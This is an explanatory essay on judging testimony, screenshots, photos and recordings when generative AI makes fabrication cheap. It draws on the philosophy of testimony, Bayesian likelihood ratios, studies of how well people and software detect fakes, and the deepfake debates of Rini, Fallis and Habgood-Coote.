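# Weighing first-person testimony and personal records when they can be cheaply fabricated

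## What counts as first-person evidence, and why have people relied on it?

First-person evidence is what people offer from their own lives to support a claim, such as an account of a car accident or a photo of a dismissal letter. Courts, newspapers, doctors and survey researchers depend on it because no investigator is present for most of what happens to people. People have always trusted it partly because it took effort to fake. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and sound on request, has removed most of that effort. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a detailed account of a job that nobody ever held, and an image generator can produce the staff badge. Someone tried this combination on reporters in a 2026 hoax about a food-delivery company.

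*First-person testimony* is a person's statement about what they themselves saw, did, felt or lived through, as when a neighbor says she watched a van back into a parked car. A *self-report* is testimony that answers a researcher's question, as when a patient rates her pain at seven out of ten on a study form. An *artifact* is an object that someone offers in support of a claim, such as a screenshot, a recording, a document or the neighbor's photo of the van's license plate. People usually offer testimony and artifacts together, and the artifact tends to need the testimony more than people notice. The neighbor's photo shows that the van was there, but she has to explain that it hit the parked car.

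### Who made it, what it is, and whether it is true

People who doubt a piece of evidence tend to ask whether it is "real", which conflates three separate questions: whether a person made it, whether it is what it is presented as, and whether its content is true.

Archivists learned to distinguish the last two long before computers. In *Diplomatics*, Duranti (1989) explains the terms of that discipline, which studies how documents are created and what form they take. A document is genuine when it is what it purports to be, and historically authentic when the events it attests took place. It can have either property without the other. Duranti notes that fires and invasions often destroyed medieval charters. Without a charter, an owner's rights counted as non-existent, so owners composed new ones with the same information and counterfeit seals. These forgeries had true contents. Conversely,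 a birth certificate on which a clerk accidentally entered the wrong date is genuine, but its content is false.

AI has made the question of who composed the words seem urgent, though it is often the least useful of the three. Suppose a woman with weak English finds that her bank has charged her twice for one transfer. She explains this to a chatbot in Portuguese, and it produces a fluent English complaint, which she sends. A machine composed every sentence. The complaint is still what it purports to be, a complaint from this customer, and the money is still missing. Another customer types his own complaint, spelling mistakes and all, about a "fraudulent" payment that he made himself. A bank that screened out machine prose would reject the honest complaint and keep the dishonest one. Only the second complaint is *fabricated*, a word that means made to support something false. (The replacement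 charters, on this usage, were forged but not fabricated.)

The woman's case is not unusual. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 687,241 consumer complaints and estimated that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in US financial complaints was LLM-assisted. The share was 19.9% in areas with fewer college graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. In academic writing, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (Lin and Zhu, 2026) found significantly more LLM assistance among non-native English speakers than among native speakers.

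An estimate for a whole body of text does not identify which complaints were written with AI help, and detectors that judge single texts have a poor record. In a 2023 test that *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) revisits, seven detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by Chinese students, against 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were wrongly flagged by all seven. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) points out that simple manipulations can also let machine text evade detection. Newer detectors may do better, but even a perfect one would not show whether a complaint is true, such as whether the bank charged a customer twice.

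Language models mostly preserve the facts when they reword a person's account. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two models rewrite real financial complaints in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, location and social class, and told them to preserve every fact. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One flagged a material change of fact, meaning one that could affect the outcome, in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%. No complainant had checked these rewrites. A person who knows what happened can catch such errors if her English is good enough to notice them, which is the difficulty for the woman with the double charge.

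Wording also affects whether a claim succeeds, but not whether it is true. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarizes a study by Shin and Kim of more than 820,000 complaints, which found that LLM-assisted complaints were more likely to win relief from the firm. People making false complaints can also use LLMs to improve their wording.

### Claims others can check and claims only the speaker can observe

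A dismissal leaves evidence beyond the word of the person who reports it, such as a letter, a last payslip and a manager's memory of the meeting. A payment appears in the accounts of both the payer and the recipient. Such claims can be checked in principle, but doing so may be hard in practice. An employer, for example, may hold all the records of a dismissal and have strong reasons to withhold them.

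Pain, fear and preference are different, because only the speaker observes them. In the notes to its revised definition of pain, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) states that pain is always a personal experience, that nobody can infer it solely from activity in sensory neurons, and that others should respect a person's report of it. It adds that speech is only one of several behaviors that express pain. A limp or a flinch is therefore some evidence, but there is no independent record to check the report against.

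That respect is a sensible default in a clinic, where the patient is physically present. When a description of chronic pain appears on a website, readers may doubt that the patient exists. Most real accounts mix claims about feelings with facts that others can check. Someone who describes being afraid of a supervisor will usually also mention a workplace, a month, or a shift pattern. An investigator can check those details, but false ones count against the rest of the account more than accurate ones support it, since a person can work the shifts and invent the fear. Survey answers and ratings often contain nothing an investigator can check.

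### Hume and Reid on taking someone's word

Philosophers have long argued about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. Most agree that people learn a great deal from what others tell them (Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*), but they disagree about how and when.

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that the only ground for trusting witnesses is experience of how often reports have matched the facts. Experience shows that people have fairly tenacious memories, some inclination to truth, and a sense of shame when caught lying. (The philosopher Regina Rini has since extended this last point to the chance that a recording will expose the lie.) Without that experience, Hume wrote, we would never place "the least confidence in human testimony". Testimony therefore deserves less credit when witnesses are few, contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist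 too violently. It also deserves less credit the more unusual the reported event is.

This view is called reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, it requires a hearer to have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and no unanswered reason to think it false. Global reductionists want evidence that people in general tell the truth. Nobody can gather it alone, because checking Alice's word means relying on Bill's, and checking Bill's means relying on someone else's. Local reductionists want evidence only that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did, practiced something close to the local version. According to the Open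 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they accepted a report as authentic only after examining each link in the chain of people who had passed it on.

The standard objection to local reductionism is that it requires too much of listeners. A traveler who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel knows nothing about his track record, yet she seems entitled to believe him. People are also not good at distinguishing lies from truths. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) cites research that puts their average accuracy at around 54%, barely better than chance.

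Thomas Reid argued, in a chapter of his *Inquiry* (1764) reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, that experience alone cannot explain our confidence that people will go on using words honestly, because experience concerns the past. A promise to be honest cannot explain it either, since relying on the promise already assumes that the speaker is truthful. Reid concluded that human nature contains two matching principles. The first is a propensity to speak the truth, which he found even in great liars, writing that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". The second is a disposition to believe what others tell us, which is unlimited in children until they meet with deceit.

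Modern anti-reductionists, following Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is an undefeated reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. The usual objection is that this permits gullibility. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt or believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, and simply believing him seems irrational. Some philosophers therefore take a middle position, in which the hearer needs some positive reason for belief, though a weaker one than reductionists demand, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

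Easy fabrication directly weakens Hume's reason for trusting testimony, which is past experience of honest reports. That experience comes largely from speakers whom others could catch and shame, so it is a poor guide to anonymous accounts. Reid held that lying does "violence to our nature" and that nobody lies without some temptation. Someone who orders a false story from a chatbot still has to decide to deceive, but no longer has to invent each sentence against a natural inclination to tell the truth. An anti-reductionist can reply that the mere possibility of a fake is no reason to think a particular account false. That seems right, but the reply is weaker where fakes are known to be common.

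The two camps hold fairly similar views on the anonymous post, because some anti-reductionists also require the hearer to stay alert for reasons to doubt. They differ more over private experience. A follower of Hume has no independent facts against which to check a stranger's reports of pain and must rely on the stranger's honesty about other things, whereas a follower of Reid can start by believing the reports. It is hard to see how medicine or survey research could begin without something like Reid's starting point.

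### Forged letters and doctored photographs

Forgery is about as old as documents. According to Duranti, documents in the ancient world were considered authentic because they were kept in a temple or public archive, so people began to deposit forgeries there. In the sixth century, Justinian's code introduced practical rules for recognizing forgeries. Two humanists later proved famous documents false. Petrarch did so in the fourteenth century with privileges that Julius Caesar and Nero had supposedly granted to Austria, and Lorenzo Valla did so in the fifteenth with the Donation of Constantine, a supposed grant from the emperor to Pope Silvester.

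People could also be too suspicious of documents. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, a scholar of saints' lives, set out principles for judging old parchments and wrongly declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery, which discredited every other charter of the dynasty. Most of these were kept in a Benedictine monastery, and in 1681 the Benedictine Jean Mabillon defended them in a treatise that examined about two hundred documents for their ink, script, wording, seals and many other features. Duranti dates the science of diplomatics from that treatise.

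Photography went through a similar cycle faster. In 1861 the writer Oliver Wendell Holmes joked that a lady's portrait had left the finishing artist's room ten years younger than it left the camera. In the same decade William Mumler sold portraits that showed the sitter's dead relatives floating overhead, and experienced photographers who watched him work could not find the trick. Judges were slow to become suspicious. When Georgia's supreme court admitted a photograph of a murder victim's wound in 1882, it could not conceive of a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". New York's highest court had been more careful a year earlier. It treated a photograph like a painter's portrait, which was useful once other testimony showed that it was a correct likeness, and which could still be rebutted.

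Diamantis and colleagues find this history reassuring. They argue that even "deepest fakes", their term for fakes that cost nothing to make and match authentic media in every respect, would present courts with the same problem as lying witnesses and retouched photographs, which courts handled by looking at context and letting each side attack the other's evidence. The argument is persuasive for courts, because a trial has months to run, an opponent with a motive to find the flaw, and the power to compel witnesses. Someone reading a post on a phone has none of these, so the changes since Mumler's day matter more for that reader.

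The most obvious change is that fabricating evidence has become cheaper and faster. A medieval forger needed parchment, a practiced hand and a seal, and the spirit photographer William Mumler needed a studio. A false letter was always easy to type, but it was hard to make it long, specific, consistent and right in its idiom, which a language model does in seconds.

People can now also fabricate accounts in much greater volume. For his study, Priest had two models produce 216,000 rewritten complaints in the voices of people of different ages, locations and incomes. At ten minutes each, a human writer would have needed about eighteen working years. Priest's complaints were variations on real ones, made for research, but the same procedure would produce invented ones. This undercuts the old rule of thumb that a claim is more credible when more witnesses support it, since forty similar accounts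 online may now come from one person. Hume gave less credit to a claim when it had few witnesses, and English legal treatises advised jurors faced with conflicting oaths to lean toward the side with more witnesses.

The last change is that a fabricator can now use an LLM to answer questions. A forged letter couldn't answer any, and a hoaxer who had to improvise under questioning would sooner or later contradict himself. Jeremy Bentham, writing on judicial evidence in 1827, thought rapid live questioning was the only remedy for invented testimony because it gave the liar so little time to make up answers. An LLM needs very little time. Given a character and a backstory, it can name the shift manager, explain an awkward date and sound hurt at being doubted, for as long as the questioning continues. It can make mistakes, and a questioner who knows the workplace may catch them. But Bentham assumed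 the witness would answer aloud in person, and much questioning now happens by text message.

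## How much should a screenshot or document change your mind?

Suppose that 1,000 employees each complain that a manager sent them threatening messages, and that 900 of them are telling the truth. Someone who hears one of these complaints and knows nothing else about it should think it 90% likely to be true. If the employee then shows a screenshot of the messages, how much that should change the listener's mind depends on how often truthful employees have such a screenshot and how often untruthful ones do.

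Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare true cases with false ones, so 900 truthful employees and 100 untruthful ones make odds of 9 to 1. These starting odds come from the *base rate*, the share of true cases in the group the case comes from. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should not change the listener's mind.

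### When anyone can forge a screenshot

Some truthful employees will have no screenshot because they deleted the messages, lost the phone or never thought to save anything. If 60% of truthful employees have one, and 5% of untruthful employees would forge one while forging is hard, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. A screenshot then raises the odds that a complaint is true from 9 to 1 to 108 to 1. Of the 545 employees who produce a screenshot, 540 are truthful, so a complaint with a screenshot has about a 99% chance of being true.

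An employee's complaint becomes less credible when she is asked for a screenshot and has none, because most truthful people have a record. Among employees without a screenshot, 360 are truthful and 95 are not, so her complaint is about 79% likely to be truthful.

If forging becomes easy and 60% of the untruthful employees do it, the screenshots come from 540 truthful employees and 60 forgers. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 60%, or 1, so a complaint with a screenshot is 90% credible, the same as before the screenshot was shown. A complaint without a screenshot is also 90% credible, since 360 truthful and 40 untruthful employees have none. That is about eleven points higher than when forging was hard, because a missing screenshot no longer counts against the speaker.

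The employee benefits from that gain only if the listener has adjusted. A personnel department that still insists on a screenshot would now turn away 360 truthful employees to keep out 40 untruthful ones. Nine in ten of the complaints it accepted would be true, the same share as if it had required no screenshot.

The result is much worse for anonymous strangers. Suppose that 1,000 accounts post the same accusation about managers they claim to have worked for, and that only one in ten is truthful. When forging is hard, 60 truthful strangers and 45 forgers post screenshots, so an accusation with a screenshot has about a 57% chance of being true, up from 10%. That is enough to justify a closer look. When forging is easy, there are 540 forged screenshots alongside the 60 genuine ones, and the chance falls back to 10%.

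| Who complains | Has a screenshot? | Credibility when forging is hard | Credibility when forging is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 90% truthful | Yes | 99% | 90% |
| Employees, 90% truthful | No | 79% | 90% |
| Strangers, 10% truthful | Yes | 57% | 10% |
| Strangers, 10% truthful | No | 4% | 10% |

In the last column, the answer depends entirely on the base rate. This is a problem because listeners seldom know the base rate and often disagree about it. Good evidence used to make that disagreement matter less. Suppose two people hear the same complaint, and one starts out 90% sure it is true while the other is 50% sure. A screenshot with a likelihood ratio of 12 brings them to 99% and 92%, which is close to agreement. A screenshot with a ratio of 1 leaves them at 90% and 50%, still disagreeing about how often such complaints are true.

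The step from 5% to 60% is a strong assumption, though. Untruthful people may not forge a screenshot even when it is easy. Some never think of it, and others realize that the company may hold its own copy of the messages, which would expose a forgery. If 20% of the untruthful employees forged a screenshot, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and a complaint with a screenshot would still be about 96% credible (25% for a stranger). The estimate therefore depends on how often people in this position fake this kind of evidence, and showing that an image generator can do it in seconds doesn't measure that.

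The ratio can also fall below 1. If liars knew that everyone would ask for a screenshot and 80% of them had one ready, compared with 60% of truthful employees, then having one would count slightly against the speaker. Acting on that would be justified only with good data on forgers, which hardly anyone has.

### Ten screenshots from one phone

Ten screenshots from an employee seem to make a much stronger case than one. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3 and all ten were independent, their combined ratio would be 3^10, or 59,049, which would raise the anonymous stranger's 10% to near certainty.

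Multiplying the screenshots' likelihood ratios is valid only if, once we know whether the claim is true, one screenshot makes the next neither more nor less likely. Forged screenshots don't meet this condition, because someone who has faked one conversation can fake nine more in the same sitting. After the first screenshot, further ones are quite probable whether the person is truthful or not. Their ratios are therefore close to 1, and ten screenshots together are worth little more than one. Ten screenshots do give a careless forger more chances to contradict himself over a date or a name, but a language model is good at keeping such details consistent.

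A screenshot deserves more weight when it is supported by evidence that the person sharing it could not also have fabricated. If an employee shares a screenshot of messages, a colleague may have received similar ones on her own phone, or the company's server may hold copies that the employee could not alter. Twenty accounts reposting the screenshot add no such support, because they all rely on the same image.

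### Fallis on what recordings still tell us

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, used the same ratio to argue that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce how much information videos carry to viewers.

Fallis borrowed his measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. On Skyrms's account, a signal carries the information that something happened if the signal is more probable when it happened than when it did not. The larger the ratio of those two probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio, the more information the signal carries. Deepfakes make it more probable that a video of a politician taking a bribe exists when no bribe took place, which lowers the ratio, so the video carries less information. The measure also depends on the viewer's abilities. Real and fake videos carry the same amount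 of information to someone who cannot distinguish them, so deepfakes reduce the value of genuine videos too.

Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga explain the point with snakes in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), their reply to Fallis. The bright stripes of the venomous coral snake warn predators away. When harmless milk snakes evolve the same stripes, the stripes become a poorer sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

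The screenshot example supports Fallis's claim about information. When forging becomes easy, the ratio drops from 12 to 1, and by his definition the screenshot carries no information about the threats. The 540 truthful employees with real screenshots lose the benefit of them through no fault of their own.

People can still have good reason to believe the employees even when screenshots are easy to forge. Atencia-Linares and Artiga illustrate Fallis's worry with a video of a politician's crime that had a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes and has a 50% chance afterwards. Those are probabilities after someone has seen the video, so they depend on the base rate as well as on the ratio. Among the employees, forgery could not cause a drop that large. Even if all 100 untruthful employees forged a screenshot, 540 of the 640 screenshots, or 84%, would be genuine. Among the strangers, much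 less forgery would make a screenshot nearly useless. A claim that "videos" or "screenshots" have lost their value ignores this difference between groups. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that whether people believe a fake does not necessarily depend on its technical quality.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information images carry but deny that the threat is serious, partly because several forces keep most images accurate: senders and viewers often both want accurate pictures, communities punish cheats, and faking an image has usually been harder than taking a photograph. The argument from difficulty is now much weaker. In 2022 they wrote that a convincing deepfake needed a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skill, and plenty of footage of the target, but a present-day generator needs only a sentence or two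 of description. They did concede that photographs could lose their value as evidence if deceptive images became as easy to make as accurate ones.

Their other reason is that trusting a signal can be worthwhile even when most instances of it are false. A bee loses little by visiting a flower without pollen and much more by skipping a full one, so it should keep visiting flowers even where fakes are common. Similarly, acting on an anonymous accusation with a 10% chance of being true makes sense if ignoring a true accusation would do more than nine times as much harm as believing a false one. Acting on a stranger's report of a gas leak easily meets that condition, but publishing the name of an accused manager doesn't, because a false accusation could ruin him. Their example is a world full of fake cat videos, which harm nobody. People who want a refund or a rival's dismissal have stronger motives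 to fake images than people who post cat videos, so the base rate for their images should be estimated separately.

Fallis also suspected that easily made fakes would stop some true beliefs from counting as knowledge. Matthews and Kidd develop this idea with a medical case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*. In 2019, researchers at a hospital in Israel added fake tumors to CT scans to see whether radiologists would notice. Matthews and Kidd imagine a radiologist who correctly judges a scan to be healthy, unaware that a hacker has added tumors to every other scan in the batch. The radiologist is right only by luck. Similarly, a personnel officer who believes a screenshot after forging has become easy will be right nine times in ten, but not because of the screenshot.

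### How well people spot generated material

The example so far assumes that the listener cannot tell a forged screenshot from a real one. If the listener could, screenshots would regain much of their value as evidence, because fewer forgeries would be believed. Recent experiments give little reason to rely on people's ability to spot forgeries.

AI-generated content is hardest to detect unaided when it is text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal introductions with 50–52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 2,318 judgments of news text from six families of language models. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) separated two questions that readers often merge: whether AI wrote a text and whether its content is true. Participants recognized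 AI-written text 44.6% of the time when its content was true and 58.6% when it was false. They were better at judging whether the content was true, answering correctly 65.8% and 75.1% of the time, respectively. The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the results suggest that readers should focus on what a text claims rather than who wrote it.

Practice seems to help people a great deal in recognizing machine-written text. According to *Beyond Detection* (2026), five people who regularly used language models for writing misjudged only 1 of 300 nonfiction articles when they decided by majority vote, and paraphrasing did not fool them. But these five readers are not typical of the people who receive complaints, and text from newer models may be harder to recognize.

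Images give slightly better results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 people a selection from 120 deliberately difficult pictures, and they classified 54% correctly. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) came closer to everyday disputes by using 200 real photographs of the kind people submit as evidence, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators produced a counterpart to each. Each of 136 participants without forensic training judged ten real and ten generated images. They missed 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the real images. They caught 48.5% of the images from the most deceptive generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The slowest fifth of the judgments were the least accurate, probably because people spent longer on the hard cases.

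If people judge screenshots about as well as they judged those photographs, 64.2% of genuine screenshots would pass inspection, and so would 34.6% of forged ones. "It looks real to me" would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. When forging is easy, that verdict raises the probability of an employee's complaint from 90% to 94%, and of a stranger's from 10% to 17%. "It looks fake to me" lowers them to 83% and 6%. Close inspection therefore provides some evidence, but far less than the old ratio of 12, and it would provide even less against a forger who picked the best generator.

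Receipts were the closest thing in that experiment to a screenshot or a letter, and participants called 51.3% of the real ones fake. A person with a real receipt therefore had about an even chance of being disbelieved, which helps anyone who wants to dismiss a true document.

People also mistake fake videos for real ones and real videos for fake ones. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged 36 short silent clips, half of them real, with unlimited replays. They were right 60% of the time. They identified 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image as fake, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a text description. They accepted 64% of the real clips, with the lowest rate, about 48%, for landscapes. Since they also accepted 57% of the Veo 3 clips, the verdict "looks real" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for that generator.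 The figures for individual generators are rough because each method contributed only six clips.

A larger test had similar results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to produce 16,056 fakes from the opening frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers identified 68.6% of the videos from open-source generators as generated, but only 52.9% of those from commercial systems. They identified 40.7% of the videos from Seedance 2.0, the most convincing commercial system.

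### What software adds

Software is far better than unaided readers at identifying AI-written text, with a few large exceptions. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts and caught all the test material from three recent language models. General-purpose models are becoming good at this too. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and overall capability across 61 models. Detectors were much less reliable in 2023, when they wrongly flagged most of the English-test essays by Chinese students.

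The exceptions concern text that mixes human and machine writing, which is how many people now write. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the same two detectors on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after a language model had lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A customer who asks a chatbot to polish her honest complaint might well be flagged too. When the researchers ran AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises machine prose, the detectors missed more than 96% of them. Detection therefore favors people who set out to deceive over people who only wanted help with their grammar.

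An AI detector's false alarm rate depends on which labels the user counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false alarms when GPTZero returned a plain "AI" label. Also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results made false alarms about ten times as common. GPTZero and Pangram also differ in how readily they label text as AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), they disagreed on 118 of 1,000 news articles, and Pangram labeled 108 of those AI while GPTZero labeled them human.

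The record is weaker for images and video. Tan and colleagues gave their evidence photographs to four general-purpose AI models from around the end of 2025. None of the models labeled any of the 200 real images as synthetic, whereas the human participants often rejected real images. But the models missed most of the fakes, and caught an average of only 5.9% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A flag from one of these models was therefore strong evidence that an image was fake, but the absence of a flag was almost no evidence that it was real.

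The four models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model adds little. Their errors were largely unrelated to those of the human participants, so a person and a model make a better pair than two models. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites earlier research in which groups of people judged better with a machine's verdict than without it.

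Video detectors struggle most with unfamiliar material. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on their crisis videos. On the score they used, perfect separation of real from fake earns 100% and guessing earns about 50%, so anything lower is worse than guessing. On older public benchmarks the detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6%, and on the crisis videos they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%. The researchers then simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. Detectors built on fine-tuned AI models had been catching 46.0% of the fakes, and after the simulated sharing they caught 1.4%. Most people meet such a video only after others have passed it along. (Some generators, Veo 3 among them, also embed a watermark, which is a separate kind of check.)

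### Why many flagged items are genuine

Even a detector much better than these can mislead its user if fakes are rare. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs a year, of which 2% are fake, and buys a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. It would flag 190 fakes and 98 genuine photographs, so about a third of the flagged photographs would be genuine.

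The detector flags 190 of the 200 fakes and 98 of the 9,800 genuine photographs, so about a third of the 288 flagged photographs came from honest customers. In terms of Bayes' rule, a flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 95, but the starting odds that a photograph was fake were only 1 to 49. If half of the photographs were fake, the same detector would be wrong about roughly one flagged photograph in a hundred. A seller who quotes only the 95% and the 1% leaves out the share of photographs that are fake, which the insurer needs to estimate how many honest customers it will accuse.

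False-alarm rates must therefore be measured very precisely, which small tests cannot do. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still have a true false-alarm rate of around 1.5%. At that rate, if 2% of items were fake and the detector caught them all, about 42% of the items it flagged would be genuine. Samples in the thousands are more useful. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* measured false alarms on 9,687 reliably human documents and found that the rate rose on newer writing. A detector called Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human.

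The insurer would do far worse if its clerks judged the photographs by eye. With the error rates of Tan's participants, they would catch about 131 of the 200 fakes but also reject some 3,500 genuine photographs, so 96% of the customers they suspected would be honest. Real clerks would probably learn to accuse less often once they saw how rare fakes were, but they would then miss more of them.

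## Does cheap fabrication weaken trust in people's word?

Forged screenshots make genuine screenshots less useful. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argued that fake recordings do wider damage, because they also weaken the reasons people have for believing each other. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People can usually believe strangers partly because speakers fear a reputation for lying, or for talking about things they don't understand.
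2. Speakers have more to fear when a recording might expose them.
3. A recording can expose them because it is a stronger kind of evidence than someone's word. Viewers see or hear the event for themselves and need not trust anyone's report of it.
4. Once convincing fakes are common, people will stop treating recordings as that kind of evidence.

If all of this is right, speakers will have less reason to fear being caught in a lie, so their word will deserve less trust. Rini calls recordings an *epistemic backstop*, meaning that people rely on them for knowledge when testimony fails.

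### How recordings keep testimony honest

Recordings sometimes show that earlier testimony was wrong, which Rini calls *acute correction*. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Acute correction also helps when witnesses are honest but confused. Thousands of people were present when President Kennedy was shot in 1963, and they disagreed even about where the shots came from. Investigators could check their accounts against an independent record, a home movie by a spectator named Abraham Zapruder.

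The Zapruder film also misled people, as Rini concedes in a footnote. According to the journalist Max Holland, the investigating commission assumed that the film covered the whole shooting, but the first shot came before Zapruder had turned on his camera. The commission then struggled to fit three shots into the film's short span, and conspiracy theorists seized on the inconsistencies. Viewers needed to know what the film had missed, even though it was genuine.

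Rini thinks the second effect, *passive regulation*, is more important. People speak more carefully when they know that someone may have recorded the event they are describing. President Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, and Comey alleged that it was for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted on Twitter that he had tapes of their conversations, but never produced any. The hint helped Comey, because if he thought there might be tapes, he had a strong reason to tell the truth.

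The possibility of a recording gave Comey a reason to describe his conversations with Trump accurately, even if no recording existed, as long as he thought one might and that the public would believe it. Fakes can therefore do harm without fooling anyone, if they make the public doubt real recordings. Rini imagines a series of "backstop crises", in which a damaging recording appears, the person on it calls it a deepfake, and nobody can establish whether it is real. Speakers would learn that they can deny any recording. In 2020 she feared that people might have little reason to trust strangers' testimony "within a few years", though she described her claims about the consequences as speculative and somewhat vague. She supported them with historical and imagined cases, but did not measure whether people lie more when recordings lose credibility.

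People have known for decades that photographs can be altered, yet they still trust testimony. Rini's best reply to this objection is that people could check photographs against video, but have nothing similar to check video against. When a strange picture that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist went looking for the video. She adds that people could not fake video quickly enough to answer a challenge. In 2016, Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, pointing out that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked them overnight. Video generators have since made that much easier.

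### Habgood-Coote on the people behind the camera

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that someone watching a recording has to trust other people. He compares recordings to instruments, following the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A person reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, built and maintained it. Viewers of a video similarly rely on shared rules for filming, editing and publishing, and on people who punish those who break them.

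On this account, people were breaking the rules long before deepfakes, by cutting videos misleadingly, changing their speed or presenting them out of context. Deepfakes make recordings even less reliable, but they don't turn evidence like eyesight into evidence like hearsay, which is the change Rini's argument depends on.

Habgood-Coote supports this with history. In 1869, after the trial of the spirit photographer William Mumler, a New York newspaper asked who could ever again trust the accuracy of a photograph. American newspapers printed heavily retouched and composite pictures for decades afterwards, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". News photographs became trustworthy later, when journalists began to treat faking as a professional disgrace. He concludes that fakes threaten a set of social practices, and that predictions of an "epistemic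 apocalypse" misdescribe this risk. People can repair those practices by shaming fakers, closing the forums where fakes circulate and removing the profit from faking.

The history is persuasive, but it is less clear that the remedy still works. Editors could disgrace a newspaper photographer because he had a name and an employer, and because colleagues could catch him. Diamantis and colleagues object that nobody can enforce such norms against undetectable fakes, and that most people who bring recordings to court are not professionals who know the norms. Someone posting anonymously has even less to lose. Habgood-Coote was also somewhat reassured that the deepfakes of 2022 were clumsy and that good ones took a lot of skill to make, but neither is still true.

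Rini could also accept his account of recordings and keep most of her conclusion. Passive regulation works as long as speakers expect others to believe a recording, whatever their reason for believing it. A large enough loss of reliability would remove the deterrent, even if the loss were gradual. But if reliability can be lost by degrees, a partial loss leaves a partial deterrent. Suppose an accusation is as likely to be true as false. A recording with a likelihood ratio of 12 raises the probability that it is true to 92%, and one with a ratio of 3 still raises it to 75%, which would worry most liars.

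He also suggests that witnesses can check one another's accounts. If so, it would be no disaster to trust recordings only as much as testimony, since each recording would still count as one more witness. But comparing accounts has limits. The many witnesses to Kennedy's assassination could not work out the sequence of events between them. The method works better against a liar whose story several independent people can contradict.

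### Sorell on who worries about being recorded

In *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, Tom Sorell disputes a different premise, that the chance of being recorded keeps people honest in general. He imagines a man named Adam who leaves a voicemail saying he is working late when he is in a bar. If the message is for a casual acquaintance, being recorded hardly restrains him. A security camera then films Adam walking drunkenly to his car, and the police stop him soon afterwards. Adam may well admit that he has been drinking, but Sorell thinks this is probably because of the powers of the police and the penalties for drunk driving, rather than the camera. He concludes that recordings matter when testimony is disputed, as with a criminal charge, but do little for everyday testimony.

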